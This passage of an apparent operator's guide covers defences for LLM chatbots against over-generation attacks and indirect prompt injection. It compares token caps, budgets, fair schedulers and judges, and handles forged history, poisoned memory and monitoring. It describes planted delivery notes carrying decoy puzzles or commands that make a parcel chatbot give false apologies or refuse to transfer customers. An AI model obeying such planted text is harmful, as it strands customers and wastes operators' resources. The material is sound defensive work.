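Even a 30-second limit removes most of the wait, and it leaves time for honest customers' big requests, which a shorter limit could block along with the attacks. For example, a customer who needs a list of last year's deliveries for an insurance claim might need 20 seconds of computing. A 10-second limit would cut her off every time, and each new attempt would waste another 10 seconds of the server's time.

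Time limits can also cut off normal replies when the server is busy. A reply that normally takes 6 seconds may need 12 during an attack, so a 10-second limit would stop a reply that would normally finish in time. A token cap allows the same length of reply whatever the load. An operator can use the token cap as the main limit and set the time limit well above the time a reply of that length should need, to catch requests that have got stuck.

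### How caps fared against over-generation

Three of the teams that built over-generation attacks also tested caps on output length as a defense. Li and colleagues tried several on their server with four gaming GPUs. A cap of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, and at 256 tokens the server still slowed down badly. Only a cap of 128 tokens kept it stable, but they consider that too short for users to accept.

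A cap of 128 tokens per answer, roughly 90 English words, is too low for a general assistant but can work for a chatbot with one narrow job. The parcel chatbot's usual answer takes 50 tokens.

Liu and colleagues varied the cap in their server simulation, with puzzles making up a tenth of the requests. With a cap of about 4,000 tokens, the server completed 28.5 per cent fewer honest requests per minute than without the attack, and with a cap of about 32,000, it completed 49.8 per cent fewer. The puzzles replaced a tenth of the honest requests, so about 10 percentage points of each fall would have occurred even if the puzzles had been no harder than ordinary questions. The low cap therefore worked better than it appears from the raw figures. Liu and colleagues object that a low cap would also cut off legitimate long reasoning, and say that providers often allow 16,000 tokens or more for that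 reason.

In a test by Miao and colleagues, a cap of 8,192 tokens reduced the average number of requests in progress from 17.4 to 6.2, still above the normal 2.2.

If one cap covers both reasoning and answer, a model can reach it before the answer begins, as the small DeepSeek model often did under attack. A separate limit on reasoning is better because it leaves room for the answer. Some commercial models have a setting for this, which Liu and colleagues set to 32,000 tokens for Claude and Gemini. A parcel chatbot would need far less. If the model still produces no answer, ordinary software can display the delivery status directly from the lookup.

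Asking the model to be brief is a poor substitute for capping the length of its replies. Miao and colleagues tried Chain of Draft, a prompt that tells a model to keep its reasoning short. On school arithmetic, it cut the attacked DeepSeek model's average reply from about 13,300 tokens to 5,100, which was still 12 times the normal length. Accuracy fell from 70 to 35 per cent.

Chatbots with tools need a token limit for the whole question as well as for each reply, because the model writes again after every tool call. If the parcel company allows three calls per question and 500 tokens each time the model writes, one question can use at most 2,000 tokens, including the final answer. The tool chains that Zhou and colleagues built used 57,000 to 90,000 tokens. A fixed number of calls suits a service whose questions are all alike. For more varied work, *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*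 (2026), a paper on web security, lists limits that adapt to the task as a problem for further research.

### Budgets in tokens

Many services limit how many requests a user can send each minute. This works against a flood of requests, but over-generation needs only a few. A limit of ten requests a minute allows ten ordinary parcel questions, which use about 500 output tokens in total, but it also allows ten requests that each draw a 32,000-token reply, which use 320,000.

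A token budget distinguishes them if it counts hidden reasoning and covers a long enough period. Miao and colleagues limited each account to 20 requests and 10,000 tokens a minute. With these limits, the average number of requests in progress fell only from 17.4 to 16.4.

In their set-up, the attacker sent about two hostile requests a minute from 20 accounts, so each account sent one every ten minutes, about as often as an honest user. The server wrote each reply at roughly 60 tokens per second, or 3,600 a minute, so a single reply could never exceed the limit of 10,000 tokens a minute, however long it ran. A daily token budget would have a better chance of working, because at that pace, with replies of 10,000 to 15,000 tokens, each hostile account would use between 1.4 and 2.2 million tokens a day. An account sending ordinary school arithmetic problems just as often would use about 60,000.

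But attackers can open more accounts. The table shows the average number of requests in progress under three measures that target individual accounts or internet addresses.

| Measure | Attacker uses one account or address | Attacker switches between several |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking an internet address after three very long replies | 7.4 | 19.3 |
| Slowing down an account | 10.2 | 14.3 |
| Spending cap of about 100,000 tokens per account | 13.2 | 15.6 |

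The spending cap's result with several accounts is partly due to the test lasting only 50 minutes. Each of the 20 accounts had time for only about five hostile requests, too few to reach the cap. Small differences between the figures probably mean little. Stopping suspicious replies early raised the number of requests in progress to 26, compared with 17.4 without any defence. Miao and colleagues say new attacks quickly used the freed capacity, but requests arrived at a fixed pace, so stopping some early should have left fewer in progress. A fault in the set-up or chance variation seems more likely.

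*SHIELD* (2026), which proposes a defence against such attacks, argues for protecting the system as a whole instead of slowing down individual users. The results with several accounts support this, and so does indirect injection. If the stranger's delivery note contains a decoy problem, the software counts the extra tokens against the daily budget of the customer who asked about her parcel. One decoy of 21,000 tokens could use up that budget, and the defence would then lock out the victim. The cap on each question has to be much lower than the budget for each user, so that one bad answer doesn't stop her from asking again.

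### Sharing a server fairly

A company that runs its own model can also change the order in which the server takes requests. Most servers take them in order of arrival, so one heavy user can delay everyone else. In *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) proposed the Virtual Token Counter, in which the server counts the tokens it has processed for each user. Whenever it has room for another request, it takes one from the waiting user with the lowest count.

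In the tests, an output token counts twice as much as an input token because it takes more work to produce. The length of a reply isn't known in advance, so the server updates each user's count as the model writes. When a user returns after a break, the server raises that user's count towards the others'. Otherwise, someone could send nothing for a while and then take a large share of the server's capacity.

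Sheng and colleagues proved a limit on how unequal the service can become. If two users both always have requests waiting, the difference between the service they have received is at most

2 × max(w_in × L, w_out × M),

where w_in and w_out are the weights of input and output tokens, L is the longest input allowed, and M is the number of tokens the server can hold in memory at once. On their main test server, M was 10,000 and w_out was 2, so the difference could not exceed the equivalent of 20,000 output tokens, however long the two users competed.

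In one experiment, one user sent 30 requests a minute, less than half of what the server could handle. A second user kept increasing their requests until they exceeded half the server's capacity. The first user's response time stayed roughly the same. Unlike a limit on requests, the method wastes no capacity, because a heavy user can use whatever the others leave unused.

The misbehaving user in that experiment sent too many requests of normal length, not a few enormous ones. The Virtual Token Counter never interrupts a reply once it has begun, so a very long reply stays in memory until it ends or reaches the cap.

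Li and colleagues tested a version that does interrupt replies, pausing each one after 1,024 tokens and sending it to the back of the queue. This protected a larger server from a single attacker sending ten ThinkTrap prompts a minute. But honest users who needed long answers had to wait through repeated interruptions, and several attackers at once could still congest the queue. The mathematics of the original method suggests the same weakness. Sheng and colleagues' upper limit on a light user's wait doesn't depend on how many requests the others send, but it grows with the number of users, and every extra account counts as a user.

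Later researchers have tried to measure each user's share more accurately. In *Equinox*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that many short requests and a few long ones can contain the same number of tokens but load the server very differently. Their scheduler predicts the length of each reply and the time it will take, and combines these predictions with measures of how well the server is using its hardware. They report that users waited up to 60 per cent less for the first token than with the Virtual Token Counter, and that fairness improved by 13 per cent.

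Such a scheduler may be fairer to honest users but weaker against attackers. To compensate for slow service, one part of its score divides a request's tokens by a number that grows with the expected time. A 10,000-token reply that takes 200 seconds therefore adds only about six times as much to a user's score as a 100-token reply that takes 2 seconds. The Virtual Token Counter would add about a hundred times as much. A hostile prompt that looks like a short question could also make the scheduler's predictions wrong.

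Schedulers that share a server's time fairly among customers do little against a planted decoy, because each affected customer has asked one ordinary question and all of them are waiting for overlong replies.

### Recognising a hostile reply while the model writes it

An operator could also try to stop only the replies that look hostile. Li and colleagues' server checked its output for repeated four-token sequences. Checking every reply slowed the server from the start, and it still collapsed after a few dozen hostile prompts. The attacked models repeated ideas in different words, which the check missed.

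Liu and colleagues combined a check for unnatural input with two GPT-4o judges, one for the prompt and one for the first 2,000 tokens of output. Together, these caught every prompt from the older Engorgio method, but only a tenth of the decoy problems and 1.6 per cent of the team's own puzzles, which read like ordinary logic problems. Checking the complete reply gives the judge more evidence, but by then the server has already generated it. Operators are better off capping the length of every reply than trying to identify which ones need a cap.

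### Getting the customer to her answer

Caps keep the server running, but the parcel customer with a false apology on her screen still doesn't know where her medicine is. She would naturally start again, but a new chat about the same parcel would retrieve the same note, and a restart helps only if it removes the cause of the problem. The software could offer a clean restart that leaves out earlier messages, stored memory and optional material such as delivery notes. The chatbot would then have only the operator's instructions, her question and the status from the lookup.

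Chatbots that keep the conversation in the visitor's browser need protection against forged history. The server can sign the conversation with a code computed from the text and a secret key. When the browser sends the conversation back, the server computes the code again and rejects the history if the two codes differ. The signature has to cover every message and the order of the messages, because otherwise an attacker could delete a message or copy one from another chat. It is simpler to keep the history on the server, as the makers of the most popular plugin chose to do. Neither method removes a command that arrived through a delivery note, because the chatbot really did write the false reply that is in the history.

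Users need a page where they can read and erase each stored memory. The page should also name the document or website each entry came from. If a user finds a preference for maintenance messages that was saved while she was reading a stranger's document, she can work out what happened. A button for chatting without memory would let her test whether memory is causing the problem before she deletes anything.

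Error messages should come from ordinary software and appear outside the chat. If the company always displays real announcements in a banner at the top of the page, and the chatbot's introduction mentions this, users can more easily doubt an apology inside the chat. A useful error message states that the chatbot has failed, that the parcel is unaffected, and where users can now check its status.

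Two months after launching its chatbot, Ask Anxia, the charity Anxiety UK added a fallback reply for questions the chatbot could not match. *Implementation of Anxiety UK's Ask Anxia Chatbot Service* (Collins, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the chatbot's first 18 months or so. Ask Anxia recognises certain words and replies with one of 315 texts written by staff, so inserted commands can't change what it says, but it can misunderstand a question. The fallback reply tells users that the chatbot is not sure how to answer, and directs them to the website's search bar and to the staff's contact details and opening hours.

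From May 2022, the chatbot gave this reply more often and irrelevant replies less often. Collins and colleagues consider this an improvement, because people may give up after an irrelevant answer but know where to go next after an honest admission. That is plausible, but they observed a service that staff kept adjusting, and they did not compare different messages in an experiment or measure frustration. Maslych and colleagues did compare ways of filling a delay in a virtual-reality experiment, but a delay before an answer is a smaller problem than a failed conversation.

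Staff can't always take over. People sent 57 per cent of their questions to Ask Anxia outside the charity's office hours. An operator whose customers write at night needs an alternative that works without staff or a language model, such as a form that takes a tracking number and displays the status. A service for people in distress needs to show the number of a crisis line that is open all night.

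When staff are available, the button for reaching them should work independently of the chatbot. If the model decides when to transfer a customer, an inserted command can tell it never to do so. The software should pass on the conversation so that the customer doesn't have to repeat it, but mark the chatbot's replies as unreliable, or the employee may believe the false apology too. If a note affects 100 customers and each call takes five minutes, the calls will take more than eight hours of staff time. People waiting for medicine should be able to say so and move to the front of the queue.

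### What to watch

The operator has to watch the conversations as well as the servers to notice something like the parcel note. Over-generation can be detected by counting the tokens used per question, including hidden reasoning. It is easier to see in the longest few per cent of replies than in the average, which hardly changes when only a few conversations are affected.

An attack that causes refusals or apologies raises the share of conversations that end in one. This figure, too, can hide a local attack. Suppose the parcel company has 10,000 conversations a day and 2 per cent normally end in an apology. If the note spoils all 100 conversations about one depot, the company's overall rate rises only to about 3 per cent, which might look like normal variation, while the depot's rate jumps from 2 to 100 per cent. The software should therefore break the figures down by depot, document and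 tool.

Users' behaviour can reveal failures that aren't apparent from the chatbot's replies. Collins and colleagues cite an analysis of about 20,000 exchanges with a Taiwanese bank's chatbot, in which customers rephrased their questions or gave up when conversations stalled. Software can count questions that a customer repeats in similar words. It can also count requests for a "human" or an "agent", which Ask Anxia already recognises. Swearing and capital letters are weaker signs, because many frustrated people stay polite. An abandoned chat is ambiguous, since satisfied customers also leave without saying goodbye, but it is stronger evidence of a failure if the same customer telephones within the hour.

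A fluent, reassuring answer that leaves out something important would not show up in any of these figures, so somebody has to read conversations. Anxiety UK's staff graded an average of 155 replies a week, and replies to 60 per cent of all questions in the period Collins and colleagues analysed. The staff rated two-thirds of the graded replies good and 18 per cent bad.

A random sample of that size would not help a larger company much. If the note spoiled 100 of 70,000 conversations in a week, the sample would contain only 0.2 of them on average. Staff would find more of them by reading conversations in which the customer repeated a question, asked for a person or telephoned afterwards. They should also read a few chosen at random, because someone who believes a false answer has no reason to complain.

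### Attack or fault?

When the figures look wrong, the operator can start by checking who is affected and when the trouble began. A fault in a software update usually begins with the update and affects everyone. Trouble at the model's provider also affects other companies that use the same model. A planted command affects the people whose questions retrieve a particular text, and the trouble may begin when someone posts or edits that text.

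The most direct test is to run a failed conversation again with parts of its context removed. If the false apology disappears when the software leaves out the delivery notes, one of them is probably responsible. If a single note out of 20 is the cause, the operator can find it in about five rounds by removing half at a time. Each round needs several repetitions, because a model may give different answers to the same text. If the apology remains even with no notes, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the lookup or the system prompt.

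This works only if the operator has kept a record of everything the model read. The record will contain customers' names and addresses, so the operator should restrict access to it and delete it after a few weeks.

Finding the text that caused the problem doesn't prove that anyone meant harm. A sender might complain in a note that the tracking page never works, and the chatbot might repeat it as fact. Text that addresses a chatbot or tells it what to say to customers is much stronger evidence of an attack, as are similar notes on several parcels from the same sender. In either case, the company should stop the chatbot from reading the note, and can decide later whether to call the police.

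### Where a small operator should start

A small company will probably see many more faults than attacks, so it should begin with measures that help in both cases. The first is to give users a way round the chatbot, with a visible telephone number and a lookup form that works without it. This costs little and helps whatever has gone wrong, including failures nobody foresaw.

Caps on tokens, reasoning and tool calls come next, because they are mostly settings and without them an attack can use up a month's allowance in an afternoon. The company should ask its provider for a warning well before the allowance runs out. A spending limit that switches off the chatbot protects the company's money but also cuts off customers, as the attacker wanted, so the website should then send them to the lookup form.

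The company should then move the conversation history to the server and start recording what the model reads. Recording has to begin before any monitoring, because the company can't reconstruct later what the chatbot retrieved. Long-term memory can stay off unless customers need it, so the company doesn't have to build a page for inspecting it.

Once a small company has records in place, it will probably learn more from reading failed conversations for an hour a week than from an elaborate alarm system, because it has too little data for reliable statistics. Daily token budgets for each user become worthwhile once customers have to log in, because without a login anyone can get a new budget by opening another browser. Fair scheduling is the last priority, and only for a company that runs its own model, because a company that rents one can't control the provider's queue.
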